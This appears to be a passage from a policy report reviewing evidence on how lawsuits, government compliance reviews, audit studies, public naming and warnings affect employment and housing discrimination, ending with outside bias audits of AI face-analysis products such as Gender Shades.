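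### When the threat of a suit discourages hiring

In 1991 the legal scholars John Donohue and Peter Siegelman pointed out that discrimination suits had shifted over the decades from hiring to firing. They argued that this could discourage employers from hiring the people the law protects, because an employer can be sued for firing someone only if it hired that person.

Suppose one rejected Black applicant in 10,000 wins $100,000 for not being hired, and one new Black employee in 500 wins the same amount after being fired. The expected legal cost is then $10 for rejecting a Black applicant and $200 for hiring one. An employer thinking only about lawsuits would save $190 by rejecting the applicant. Raising damages tenfold would raise the saving to $1,900. The incentive reverses only if suits over hiring become more likely than suits over firing.

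The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it possible to test this argument because it raised the amount workers could win. The number of federal job-discrimination suits more than doubled between 1991 and 1995. In *The Unintended Consequences of the '91 Civil Rights Act*, Oyer and Schaefer (2003) used large government surveys to compare protected and unprotected workers before and after the act. Women's employment stayed on its existing trend. Hours worked by Black men fell about 2% relative to those of white men.

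Oyer and Schaefer found that Black employment grew after the act only in the industries where it was already highest. In the middle third of industries ranked by Black employment, the Black share of workers rose from 6.67% in the mid-1980s to 7.29% just before the act, then fell to 6.98%. The act's opponents had predicted instead that employers with few Black or female workers would hire by quota to avoid suits.

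They found that before the act, employers fired Black men aged 21 to 39 from about 1% of their jobs in any four-month period, twice the rate for white men of the same age. Afterwards the two rates were roughly equal. But Black men lost their jobs involuntarily as often as before, because employers now let more of them go in layoffs. A worker who loses his job along with a hundred others will find it much harder to prove discrimination, so the shift to layoffs made dismissals safer for employers. Anyone who tracked only firings would have concluded that the law had worked.

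The evidence on hiring is less secure than the evidence on layoffs. The act applied to the whole country at once, shortly after a recession, and Oyer and Schaefer accept that the recession may explain part of the fall in Black men's hours if it hit Black men harder, though their analysis adjusts for education, experience and location. The effect was also small, and they found no change in average wages attributable to the act.

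Disability law appears to have had a larger effect. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans discrimination against disabled workers in hiring, firing and pay, and requires employers to accommodate them. In *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, Acemoglu and Angrist (2001) used national survey data to compare disabled and non-disabled people before and after the law took effect. Employment fell sharply among disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40, but changed little among non-disabled workers. The drop was larger in states where workers filed more charges under the act, and at medium-sized firms, possibly because the smallest were exempt.

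Employers hired fewer disabled people, but disabled workers did not leave or lose their jobs at a different rate. Fear of lawsuits over firing probably doesn't fully explain the drop in hiring, since it should also have made employers slower to dismiss people. The cost of accommodation is a plausible alternative.

Economists still dispute how much of the decline the law caused. The surveys relied on people to report whether they were disabled, and a new law may change who does. More people were also drawing federal disability benefits in those years, which could have reduced employment even if employers changed nothing. Neither possibility easily explains why the drop was larger in states with more charges, though those states may have differed in other ways.

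### What to expect from AI vendors and their customers

On this record, a lawsuit is most likely to change a large, well-known AI vendor, especially if the suit draws national coverage. Repairs will probably go furthest where outsiders can see them. A vendor might quickly fix a product that reporters and researchers can try, but be slower to fix a version customized for one employer's internal use. Financial pressure alone is less effective, particularly against a company that has faced many suits and whose investors no longer react to them.

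Small vendors are a harder problem than small employers. An employer with 300 workers can mistreat only its own workers and applicants, so its indifference to lawsuits does limited damage. A hiring-software company of the same size might score applicants for hundreds of employers, and many of those applicants will never learn its name. It could therefore affect as many people as a very large company while remaining little known. If visibility makes sued firms change, the number of people a system scores won't reliably predict how its maker responds to a suit.

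Managerial resistance may matter less with AI systems, since a vendor can correct its model centrally. But customers often choose their own thresholds and decide which recommendations to follow, so the gap between headquarters and outlying workplaces could reappear between vendor and customers.

Software could also bring back hiring suits. A screening system can keep a record of every applicant and every score, which would give rejected applicants the evidence they usually lack. Class actions over managers' subjective decisions have struggled since the Supreme Court's 2011 ruling in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, though some remain viable, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. Applicants scored by the same program can challenge a shared practice, so they should find it easier to show that they have the same complaint. In 2025 a judge provisionally let older applicants proceed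 together in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case over hiring software.

More suits over hiring would weaken the incentive Donohue and Siegelman described, because turning an applicant away would no longer be the safe choice. But the move from firings to layoffs suggests that an employer could protect itself by going back to having recruiters skim résumés instead of repairing its screen. Skimming leaves less evidence and may be no fairer to applicants.

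## Government compliance reviews of employers

A lawsuit depends on a worker who suspects discrimination and is willing to sue. For almost sixty years, companies that sold to the federal government also faced compliance reviews, in which officials inspected their personnel records and practices without needing a complaint. President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required these companies to promise not to discriminate. It also required affirmative action, meaning active steps to recruit, hire and promote people from groups they employed too few of. The order covered employers of about a fifth of American workers until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

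### How a review worked

Employers did much of the work before any inspector appeared. A contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write an affirmative action plan for each of its establishments and update it every year. A first plan took about 108 hours to write, according to OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), the rule that formally ended the system. The employer sorted its jobs into groups and compared the share of women and minorities in each group with their share among the people available to do that work. If, for example, minorities made up 20% of the people in the area qualified to be supervisors but only 5 of a plant's 50 supervisors, the plan had to set a goal of at least 20% and list practical steps toward it.

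OFCCP could review any contractor. It claimed to pick employers whose workforce reports showed fewer women and minorities than expected for their industry and local labor market. But Kalev and Dobbin note that the economist Jonathan Leonard found reviews did not reliably reach the worst cases. In its last years the agency mostly chose large contractors, the kind of firm that also changed most after lawsuits, and it typically reviewed less than 2% of contractors a year.

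A review began with a letter giving the employer 30 days to send the plan and supporting records. Officials examined these at their desks and visited the site if they saw a possible violation. They could also look at pay and hiring data. If a test or other selection method screened out too many women or minority applicants, the employer had to show evidence that it was valid for the job. A résumé-screening program would have counted as a selection method.

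OFCCP asked employers for a letter of commitment after a minor violation and sought a conciliation agreement after a major one, according to *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Contractor and Aramburu, 2023). A conciliation agreement could require an employer to change how it recruited, hired and promoted people, and to give back pay to those it had treated unfairly. If negotiation failed, the agency could take the employer before a Labor Department judge. In recent years, discrimination cases took more than three years on average to resolve.

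The most severe penalty was debarment, a ban on further government contracts. OFCCP rarely used it. Kalev and Dobbin cite thirteen debarments in fiscal years 1977 to 1980 and four in the next five years.

The money at stake was also small for most firms. OFCCP estimates that settling review findings recently cost supply and service contractors about $17.4 million a year, an average of about $170 for each of the roughly 102,000 establishments that had to write plans. Few repairs would be worth making to avoid an expected cost of $170 a year. So if reviews worked, either employers feared losing their contracts or the reviews changed them in some way that had little to do with expected penalties.

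### Reviews and lawsuits over three decades

The most detailed evidence that reviews changed employers comes from Kalev and Dobbin, who followed 814 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. In 2002 interviewers asked someone at each workplace, usually a personnel manager, whether it had ever had a compliance review or a discrimination suit, and when the first one took place. About a third had been through a review and two-thirds had been sued. Kalev and Dobbin matched the answers to the workplaces' annual reports to the government, which gave them 18,474 yearly observations of who held management jobs. They used a statistical model to make the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Knight and colleagues' later study of EEOC suits.

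The results are changes in odds. A group's odds are the share of managers who belong to it divided by the share who don't. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant.

| Event | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review before 1981 | +34% | +18% | +28% |
| First review 1981–1992 | +8% | −4%* | +5%* |
| First review 1993–2002 | +5%* | +3%* | +2%* |
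| First lawsuit before 1981 | −1%* | 0%* | +4%* |
| First lawsuit 1981–1992 | +10% | −3%* | −4% |
| First lawsuit 1993–2002 | +3%* | +1%* | −2%* |
| Each review, counting the first | 0%* | +3% | +3% |
| Each lawsuit, counting the first | +2% | +2% | +2% |

A 34% rise in odds would take white women from 15% of managers, the median in the sample, to about 19%. A 28% rise would take Black men from 1.3% of managers, the average in 1971, to about 1.7%. These changes are modest in absolute terms, but white women's average share of management rose by only 11 percentage points over the three decades.

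The gains from the early reviews also lasted. At firms first reviewed in the 1970s, the odds that a manager was a Black man were 25% higher in that decade, 26% in the 1980s and 24% in the 1990s. For Black women the effect grew from a statistically insignificant 11% in the 1970s to 30% in the 1990s. The model counts later reviews separately, so repeat reviews don't explain these lasting gains. First reviews in the 1980s produced smaller gains for white women and Black men in that decade, which were no longer detectable by the 1990s.

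Lawsuits had weaker effects than reviews, and those effects depended less on who was president. Each suit raised the odds for all three groups by about 2%. Among workplaces that had been sued, the median had faced six suits, which would raise the odds for Black men by roughly 12%. That is less than half the effect of a single early review, even before subtracting the setback that followed a first suit in the 1980s.

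Kalev and Dobbin say reviews became less effective because the Reagan administration did more of them but made them quicker and less demanding. It cut OFCCP's staff to about half its 1978 level of 1,700. The number of people receiving back pay through the agency fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986.

### Routines, incentives and the limits of the study

Kalev and Dobbin argue that a compliance review changes an employer's routines, such as where it recruits and how it chooses people to promote, and that these changes continue after the inspectors leave. They argue that a lawsuit changes the employer's incentives, but that this effect fades unless another suit renews it. They cite research finding that leaders of companies sued repeatedly often defended their existing practices and treated each case as an isolated problem.

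However, the study didn't observe routines changing. Its model adjusts for written personnel rules, diversity programs and affirmative action plans, so the effect of an early review must have come through something else, perhaps how seriously managers took the rules. Having more written personnel rules was, if anything, associated with slightly lower odds that a manager was Black. An inspector who only got an employer to write better policies would probably not have achieved much.

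Tougher penalties might also explain the results, since reviews in the 1970s led to back pay and debarment more often than later ones. Kalev and Dobbin reply that lawsuits also punish companies, so they should have had similar effects if punishment were the reason. That argument isn't decisive, because a company that depends on government contracts may fear losing them much more than it fears paying damages.

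The dates are another weak point. The people interviewed had worked at their establishment for eleven years on average, so most arrived long after the 1970s. Of those who reported a review, 18% couldn't date the first one, and for lawsuits the figure was 32%. The researchers estimated the missing dates statistically, and found slightly stronger results when they left those workplaces out. Neither step corrects for reviews that everyone had forgotten. A review that transformed hiring is more likely to be remembered 25 years later than one that changed nothing, which would make early reviews look more effective than they were.

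The finding about early reviews also rests on few workplaces, probably a few dozen, since only about 4.5% of the yearly observations come after a first review in the 1970s. If OFCCP did tend to pick employers with few women and minorities, those employers had the most room to improve and might have caught up without a review. Comparing a workplace with its own past doesn't remove this problem, although Leonard's finding that the agency often chose its targets poorly makes it less serious.

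### Gains at federal contractors before 2004

Leonard's figures for 1974 to 1980, which Kalev and Dobbin summarize, come from government records, so they don't depend on memory. Black men's share of employees rose from 5.8% to 6.7% at contractors and from 5.3% to 5.9% at other firms. Black women's share rose from 3.0% to 4.5% at contractors and from 4.7% to 5.9% at other firms. Compliance reviews raised Black men's employment by 7.9% and Black women's by 6.1% beyond the effect of being a contractor.

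Leonard also compared the tools OFCCP used and found that only the numerical goals in affirmative action plans predicted growth in the employment of women or minorities. Employers almost never met those goals, so the goals seem to have encouraged them to employ more women and minorities rather than acted as quotas. White women gained almost nothing from reviews in Leonard's data, but in Kalev and Dobbin's data they gained about as much from a first review as Black men did. This difference may arise because Leonard counted all employees across a six-year period, while Kalev and Dobbin counted managers across a thirty-year period.

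In a later study, Fidan Ana Kurtulus found that the Black share of the workforce grew more at contractors than at other firms between 1973 and 2003, mostly before and after the Reagan years, according to a literature review in Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), an earlier draft of the 2023 study. Another later study, by Conrad Miller, examined establishments that first became contractors between 1978 and 2004. The Black share of an establishment's employees rose by 0.88 percentage points, or about 14%, in the five years after it became a contractor. The share kept rising even after the establishment stopped being a contractor and the order no longer applied to it.

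Some of those former contractors may have kept up their efforts in the hope of winning another contract. But we would also expect the gains to last if employers had found better ways to recruit and screen applicants and saw no reason to give them up. Miller's result, which is based on much more data than Kalev and Dobbin had, therefore supports the idea that changed routines persist.

Winning a contract changes a company's hiring regardless of the rules, which complicates every comparison of contractors with other firms. In construction, for example, a federal contract increases a firm's workforce by about 8%, according to research that Amano-Patiño and colleagues cite. A growing firm may hire more Black workers simply because it needs more workers.

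### No measurable effect after 2000

Amano-Patiño and colleagues tried to separate the two. They linked employment records from 19 states (counting the District of Columbia) for 2001 to 2014 with federal contract data and OFCCP's records of its compliance reviews ("audits" in their paper). They ran three tests.

Like Miller, the first looked at establishments that became contractors. It found no significant change in the share of minority workers or of minority new hires. The top of the error range was a rise of 0.65% in the minority share. If that means percentage points, as the standard errors suggest, the result rules out large effects but not small ones.

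The second test isolated the effect of the written plan by comparing contractors with contracts just above $50,000, who had to write one, with those just below, who did not. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. The plan requirement made no significant difference either.

The third test examined the effect of audits. OFCCP audited about 1% of contractors a year, and a congressional watchdog had described its choices as unpredictable from the firms' point of view. The researchers therefore treated the timing of an audit as random, although OFCCP did not choose firms by lottery. After an audit, establishments did not employ or hire significantly more minority workers.

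The latest version of *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, which the University of Cambridge posted in May 2025, still reports no positive effect on the share of Black workers, and extends the finding to other protected groups and to earnings. The 2022 draft attributed the result to a lack of compliance, and partly to OFCCP's loss of 28% of its staff between 2001 and 2010. The 2025 version instead reports that audited establishments could comply with the law as written without changing who worked there.

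### Weak reviews or fewer easy gains

A shortage of inspectors can explain part of this. With 1% of contractors audited each year, a contractor could expect an audit about once a century, so it had little reason to take its plan seriously. But the shortage can't explain why audited firms failed to change. Either the auditors asked for too little or there was little left that an audit could fix.

The second possibility deserves some weight. In 1971 white men held 82% of management jobs in the average workplace Kalev and Dobbin studied, and many employers had obvious barriers that an inspector could tell them to remove. By 2002 the figure was 61%, and the remaining obstacles were probably harder to identify. Amano-Patiño and colleagues tested a version of this explanation on only the firms below their hiring targets and still found no effect. But those firms may also have faced obstacles that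 were hard to remove, even though they had room to hire more minority workers.

The timing fits weak enforcement better than it fits easy gains running out. Easy gains should run out gradually, but Leonard found that contractors' advantage in Black employment growth disappeared in the early 1980s, just as the government changed its approach. William Rodgers and William Spriggs, in a study that Kalev and Dobbin describe, found a larger contractor effect in 1992 than in 1982, which would be odd if the easy gains had already gone. However, Amano-Patiño and colleagues reran Miller's analysis on 1990 to 2004 alone and got a smaller effect than he had found for the full period, which supports the easy-gains explanation. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the content of a review seems to matter more than the number of reviews, since the 1980s had more reviews and they achieved less.

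In the program's last years, OFCCP estimated that supply and service contractors spent about $955 million worth of staff time a year writing, updating and keeping plans, while all contractors together spent around $10 million worth responding to reviews and the investigations that followed. A system that takes roughly a hundred times as much staff time for paperwork as for inspections encourages symbolic compliance, in which firms adopt policies or documents that signal obedience to a law without changing outcomes.

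The same could happen with AI systems. An inspector who asks an employer for every applicant's score and outcome, not just its policy on hiring software, can calculate impact ratios and ask why the software rejects so many older people or women. If the vendor then corrects the model, the correction could last more easily than a new hiring habit once the inspector stops checking. But retraining the model could undo the correction, unless someone checks again.

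### The end of Executive Order 11246

On January 21, 2025, President Trump revoked the order and told OFCCP to stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action. Within about a month the agency planned to shrink from 479 employees to 50 and from 55 offices to four, according to Constangy's *OFCCP to lay off 90% of its workforce*, a law firm's account of news reports. The cuts themselves took longer. By January 2026 the agency had 80 full-time employees, down more than 82% since September, according to DCI Consulting's *OFCCP Restructured Amid Staffing Changes* (2026).

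OFCCP still enforces federal contractors' duties toward disabled people and veterans. It resumed investigating disability complaints in late 2025, as Dian-Hansell reports in *OFCCP Actively Investigating Complaints*. In August 2026 it published rules that narrowed the disability duties and removed all of the old executive order's regulations from October 26, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* (2026).

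The Labor Department justified the repeal partly by arguing that the goals in affirmative action plans had pushed employers to choose people by race and sex, which it considers unlawful. The studies above can't fully test that claim because they measure how many women and Black workers a firm employed, and that number rises whether the firm removes an unfair barrier or starts favoring those groups. Leonard's finding that employers nearly always missed their goals suggests that few treated them as strict quotas, but some may still have favored those groups.

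The department also argued that little protection would be lost, because OFCCP reviewed few contractors and found discrimination in only 3% of cases. Opponents answered that reviews uncovered discrimination that nobody would have complained about. The low rate is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough the reviews were.

The government has kept some of the same powers for a different purpose. A March 2026 order requires contractors to promise not to treat people differently because of race or ethnicity in their contract work, and to hand over records showing whether they keep that promise. Agencies can cancel the contracts of those that break it. The promise covers disparate treatment, so a hiring program that rejects more Black applicants would not obviously violate it if no one intended that result.

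OFCCP expects the repeal to save contractors about $996 million a year, but lacked the data to estimate any change in whom they employ. If reviews still had as little effect in 2024 as they did between 2001 and 2014, ending them should change workforces very little. Miller's results suggest that employers who improved their hiring decades ago may not go back. Researchers would need the annual workforce reports to check either prediction, but the EEOC has proposed to stop collecting them.

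## Fictitious applicants, public naming and official warnings

In an audit study, researchers send matched applicants who differ in one trait, such as race, and compare how they are treated. This requires neither access to an employer's records nor a worker who suspects discrimination, and it can reveal discrimination that its targets don't notice. *Can the Government Deter Discrimination?* (Fang, Guess and Humphreys, 2019) analyzed visits by trained testers to New York apartments and found that landlords called Hispanic testers back less often than white ones, but the Hispanic testers' own ratings of how landlords had treated them showed no such gap.

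### How an audit study works

Some audits send real people to interviews or viewings, while correspondence tests use written applications from fictitious people. The researcher finds a real advertisement, writes two or more applications of similar quality, and randomly assigns them names that signal different races. She then monitors the phone numbers and email addresses on the applications for replies. If employers contact applicants with white-sounding names more often across many advertisements, the names must have caused the difference, because they were assigned at random.

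In-person testers can follow the hiring process further, but no two people behave identically. Written applications avoid that problem but capture only the employer's first response, so an employer that invites everyone to interview and then rejects the Black candidates would pass the test.

A single pair of applications proves very little. A recruiter might call one of two equally qualified applicants because she read that application first. To measure discrimination in a whole market, researchers can send a few applications to each of hundreds of employers, and these accidents will roughly cancel out. But the researchers still won't know which employers discriminated. To build a case against one firm, they have to repeat the test there until chance is an implausible explanation.

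### Tests of 108 large employers

For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, enough to study individual firms as well as the market. At each company they aimed to test 125 openings in different counties, sending each opening four applications with Black-sounding names and four with white-sounding names. Because the openings were spread out, one biased manager was unlikely to account for a company's result.

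The companies contacted applicants with Black-sounding names 2.1 percentage points less often, on a contact rate of roughly 23%. The worst fifth of companies accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The gap for applicants over 40 was smaller, at 0.6 points. Men and women did about equally well on average, but only because companies that favored men offset companies that favored women, so a regulator looking only at the average would have missed the sex discrimination.

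Industry explained about half of the variation between companies, while location explained very little. Racial gaps were smaller at federal contractors, which fits older evidence on contractors' hiring. They were also much smaller at companies that called applicants from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that central recruiting offices restrain biased local managers. The gaps varied little with which outside company ran an employer's hiring website. They therefore seem to have come mostly from employers rather than their software suppliers in 2019 to 2021, when the experiment ran.

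### How many applications it takes to judge one firm

Suppose a firm contacts 25% of white applicants, and a tester wants to know whether it contacts Black applicants 2.1 points less often. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of applications needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

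Here p is the contact rate, d is the gap, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. With p at 0.25 and d at 0.021, n is about 6,700 in each group. The tester would have to send one employer about 13,400 applications, and the recruiters would probably notice. Kline and colleagues sent each company at most 1,000. By the same formula, a test with 500 in each group can reliably detect only gaps of about 7.7 points or more.

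They got further than this by comparing applicants for the same opening, which removes some of the noise, and by using the results from all 108 companies to interpret each one. Most of the companies appeared to discriminate at least slightly, so a large measured gap at any one of them was more likely to be real than in a market where discrimination was rare. They identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, with a false discovery rate of 5%, meaning they expected only about one of the 23 to be a mistake. By contrast, testing each company separately at the 5% level would flag about five of the 108 even if none discriminated.

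Large, consistent differences are much easier to prove. Verhaeghe and Van der Bracht (2020), in *How many correspondence tests are enough to detect discrimination among single agents?*, ran ten paired tests on each of 114 Belgian estate agents. They concluded that a convincing case against one agent takes at least ten pairs, and that the number depends on how the agent discriminates and how often it answers neither applicant. If an even-handed agent treated the two applicants differently in five of ten pairs, the minority applicant would fare worse in all five only about 3% of the time.

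AI products can be even easier to test if outsiders can see their output directly, as they could in Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis systems. But a tester posing as a job applicant usually sees only the employer's decision, and so faces the same noise as before.

### Publishing employers' names

In 2024 the researchers revealed which companies they had tested, and *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) graded 97 employers by name. Because the measurements were noisy, the researchers generally ranked one company below another only if they were at least 80% confident in the order. This produced three grades, and they expected about 4% of all pairs of companies to be in the wrong order. The average racial gap in contact rates was 24% among companies with the worst grade and 3% among those with the best.

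Only two companies received the worst grade. The number rose to nine when the researchers also took each company's industry into account. Doing so makes the grades more accurate on average, but a company's grade then depends partly on how its competitors behaved. A company that had fixed its hiring in an industry where discrimination is common could reasonably object to its grade.

Kline and colleagues suggest that publicity might change companies faster than enforcement, which is slow and expensive and leaves many firms breaking the rules even after paying fines. Their experiment can't test this because it ended in April 2021, three years before they published the names. Testing it would require another round of applications to the same companies. The evidence on publicity from lawsuits and controversies over diversity is mixed.

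The experiment also didn't identify the policy or the people behind the gap it measured. A company that got a bad grade and wanted to improve would still have to investigate its own hiring, which would create the kind of evidence that firms fear.

### Announced tests in Ghent

Housing has the longest record of what happens when the people being tested know about the testing. An estate agent choosing whom to invite to a viewing makes much the same kind of decision as a recruiter choosing whom to interview, though Devos, Lippens and colleagues found that racial and ethnic discrimination is greatest in the labor market.

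In early 2015, researchers working for the Belgian city of Ghent tested its rental market. The city publicized the results and wrote to every estate agent, warning that discrimination was illegal and that more tests would follow. It didn't mention penalties or give dates for the tests. *Sensibiliserende en juridische praktijktesten op de Gentse woningmarkt* (Verhaeghe, Dinçer and Luis Vieira, 2023) compares that year's results with later rounds. It counts only advertisements where at least one of the two applicants got an invitation, and defines net discrimination as the share where only the Belgian-named applicant got one minus the share where only the minority applicant did.

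| Estate agents tested | Turkish-named men invited | Belgian-named men invited | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2015 | 36% | 51% | 26% |
| April–June 2015, after the letters | 36% | 41% | 10% |
| November 2016–November 2017 | 34% | 41% | 14% |
| February 2019 | 34% | 40% | 14% |
| June 2022–March 2023 | 23% | 29% | 19% |

The city's headline figure for 2022–23 was 18%, but that round also included women and applicants with Slovak and Ghanaian names. The figure for Turkish-named men, the only group tested in every round, was 19%.

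The fall from 26% to 10% happened because Belgian-named men got fewer invitations after the letters. Turkish-named men, whom the city wanted to protect, got no more than before. The impact ratio, the measure used for hiring, still rose from 0.71 to 0.88, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Private landlords' responses suggest that the letters changed agents' behavior, mainly at the expense of Belgian-named applicants. The city couldn't write to landlords because it had no register of them. They invited 42% of Belgian-named men before the letters and 43% afterwards, and their net discrimination against Turkish-named men changed little, from 47% to 42%. A busier spring market could have made invitations scarcer for everyone, with the letters protecting Turkish-named men from the decline. But landlords would then probably have invited fewer Belgian-named men too, although they are an imperfect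 comparison group. An employer could likewise improve its impact ratio by interviewing fewer people from the group it used to favor.

The city then turned to individual agents. In 2016 and 2017 it had all 86 agents active in Ghent tested repeatedly, some ten times, and found a significant pattern of discrimination at 12. Eleven of the 12 agreed to discuss the results with Unia, Belgium's equality body, and the city offered training to every agent. When testers returned in 2018, none of the 12 still showed a significant pattern, although two remained under suspicion and Unia filed disciplinary complaints against them. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, since a group chosen for its bad results will include a few agents who were unlucky the first time.

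By 2022–23 the number of agents had grown to 209, and many had never received a warning. Net discrimination was 12% among agents who had also been tested in 2016–17 and 20% among the rest, which may mean that the earlier campaign had a lasting effect. But agents based in Ghent also discriminated less than agents from elsewhere (11% against 24%), and both gaps may partly reflect the same difference between established local firms and firms that work there only occasionally.

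Verhaeghe and colleagues overstate their evidence when they attribute most of the remaining ethnic discrimination to 17 agents. They rely on the overall rate falling from 16% to 6% when those agents are excluded, but removing the agents with the worst results would lower the rate even if they had only had bad luck. The standard of proof was also low for 16 of the 17. An agent could qualify with two unequal pairs if both went against the minority applicant, which would happen a quarter of the time to an even-handed agent with two unequal pairs. Still, eight of the 17 had already gone through the 2016–17 tests, so a warning was probably not enough for some of them. Belga News Agency's *Landlords discriminate against tenants with foreign names, tests confirm* reported that the organization running the tests would refer persistent discriminators to the profession's disciplinary chamber.

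Discrimination may also have moved to a stage that written applications don't reach. Testers posing as owners phoned 91 agents and, in most of the calls, asked them not to rent to ethnic minorities. Only one agent agreed outright, and 23 explicitly refused. But 35 avoided the question, some by suggesting a meeting in person, and others offered to draw up a list of candidates and let the owner choose. A firm can do something similar with a hiring model by fixing the screening step that outsiders test and leaving the final choice to a biased manager.

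### Warnings by phone and email

Ghent warned every agent at once, so nobody knows what the agents would have done without the letters. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem in New York, where the city randomly decided which landlords and brokers to warn. Between April 2012 and December 2013, teams of three testers, one white, one Black and one Hispanic, arranged to view the same advertised apartments. The experiment divided 653 landlords and brokers into three groups. The first received no call. The second got a call from the city's human rights commission about two hours before the first viewing, reminding them of their obligations under fair housing law. The third got the same reminder plus a warning that violations could cost up to $250,000.

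Landlords who received no call followed up with 21.3% of white testers and 14.9% of Hispanic testers after the viewing. The call that mentioned penalties narrowed this gap by 6.6 points, enough to close it. The simple reminder narrowed it by 3.7 points, which could easily have been chance. Neither call detectably helped Black testers. Their gap with white testers was about 2 points wider after the call that mentioned penalties, though this too could have been chance.

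Even the result for Hispanic testers is uncertain. It narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.056) and was the most promising of several comparisons. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers could not rule out that the calls had no effect. But the sample was too small to detect effects of about 6 points reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings fail either. It casts some doubt on the idea that a larger threatened penalty works better, because the effects of the two kinds of call were statistically indistinguishable.

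The effect of a warning may also fade. In *Can information help Lakisha and Jamal find housing?*, Murchie, Pang and Schwegman (2021) randomly chose landlords to receive an email about fair housing law. Those landlords became more likely to answer Black applicants one day and one week later, but the effect then faded quickly. The New York testers visited within hours of the calls, so their results don't show whether a phone warning's effect lasts longer. A notice to AI vendors might prompt a quick check of their products, but if its effect wears off as quickly as that of these emails, regulators would need to repeat the notice or follow it with tests.

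### No general decline since the early 2000s

*The State of Rental Discrimination* (Verhaeghe, Devos and colleagues, 2026) combined 114 studies from 31 countries, published between 2002 and 2024, and found no downward trend in ethnic discrimination in either Europe or North America. Discrimination should have fallen if testing and tougher laws had worked broadly. Earlier reviews that reached back to the 1970s did find a decline. Estate agents discriminated less than private owners on ethnic grounds, but not on other grounds.

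The level of discrimination is less certain than the lack of a trend. On average, ethnic minority applicants got 21% fewer positive responses than majority applicants. But small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction can reduce an estimate too much when studies differ as much as these do. For applicants with Arab, North African or Turkish names, the correction only reduced the estimate from 28% fewer positive responses to 23%.

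In September 2026 VUB, the Brussels university that led the review, published Verhaeghe's explanation that anti-discrimination laws often remain "paper tigers" because nobody enforces them effectively (VUB, 2026). He told The Brussels Times that legal testing in the 1980s and 1990s was partly responsible for the lower rates in the United States (*Europe worse than North America for race discrimination in renting*, 2026). This is his interpretation, since the review didn't examine enforcement. American cities are also more diverse, as he noted, and that could lower the rates without any testing.

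### Who can sue on test evidence

A test threatens a firm with liability only if someone can use it in a legal case. The leading US decision is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). A fair housing group in Virginia sent a Black tester and a white tester to ask a company about apartments. The company told the Black tester that it had none and the white tester that it had vacancies. The Supreme Court allowed the Black tester to sue, even though she never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester had received truthful information, so he could not sue on that ground. The Court also let the group sue over the company's alleged harm to its counseling and referral services.

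Later decisions have made such suits harder. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held that people seeking damages in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, and that a violation of their statutory rights is not enough by itself. Defendants can argue that testers suffered no such harm because they never wanted what they applied for. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court called *Havens* an unusual case and ruled that an organization can't gain the right to sue merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's conduct. A group whose only loss is the cost of running its tests may now find it hard to sue.

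Job testers are in a weaker legal position because Title VII contains no comparable right to truthful information about vacancies. A federal appeals court in Chicago let testers sue under Title VII in 2000, but one in Washington had been less receptive in 1994. In 2021, Kline and colleagues described the question of whether testers can sue as unresolved. Correspondence tests raise another problem because a fictitious applicant can't claim an injury.

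Belgian law makes test results more useful. The organization that ran Ghent's tests can complain to the estate agents' professional body free of charge, and that body can suspend an agent or withdraw the agent's license. In court, the evidence only has to be strong enough to create a presumption of discrimination.

In the United States, the most straightforward legal use of a large correspondence study may be to help the EEOC decide whom to investigate. But Kline and colleagues report that its commissioners filed an average of only 13 charges of their own a year from 2016 to 2019. At that rate, filing charges against the 23 companies Kline and colleagues identified would take the commissioners almost two years, even if they filed no others.

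## Outside tests of AI products and what vendors repaired

In an outside test, people the vendor neither hired nor controls test an AI product. This works much like an audit study of employers, except that researchers can easily repeat it to see what the vendor changed. The clearest before-and-after case remains Gender Shades, the 2018 study of commercial face-analysis systems, which researchers later repeated.

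### Gender Shades and the retest

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They grouped the portraits by sex and skin tone and counted each product's mistakes. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

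The researchers sent the companies their results before publishing them. Security researchers do the same when they find a weakness in software, so that its maker has time to fix it.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The retest also covered Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which Gender Shades had tested. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

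| Vendor | Original audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. IBM's product still misclassified about one in six of these women.

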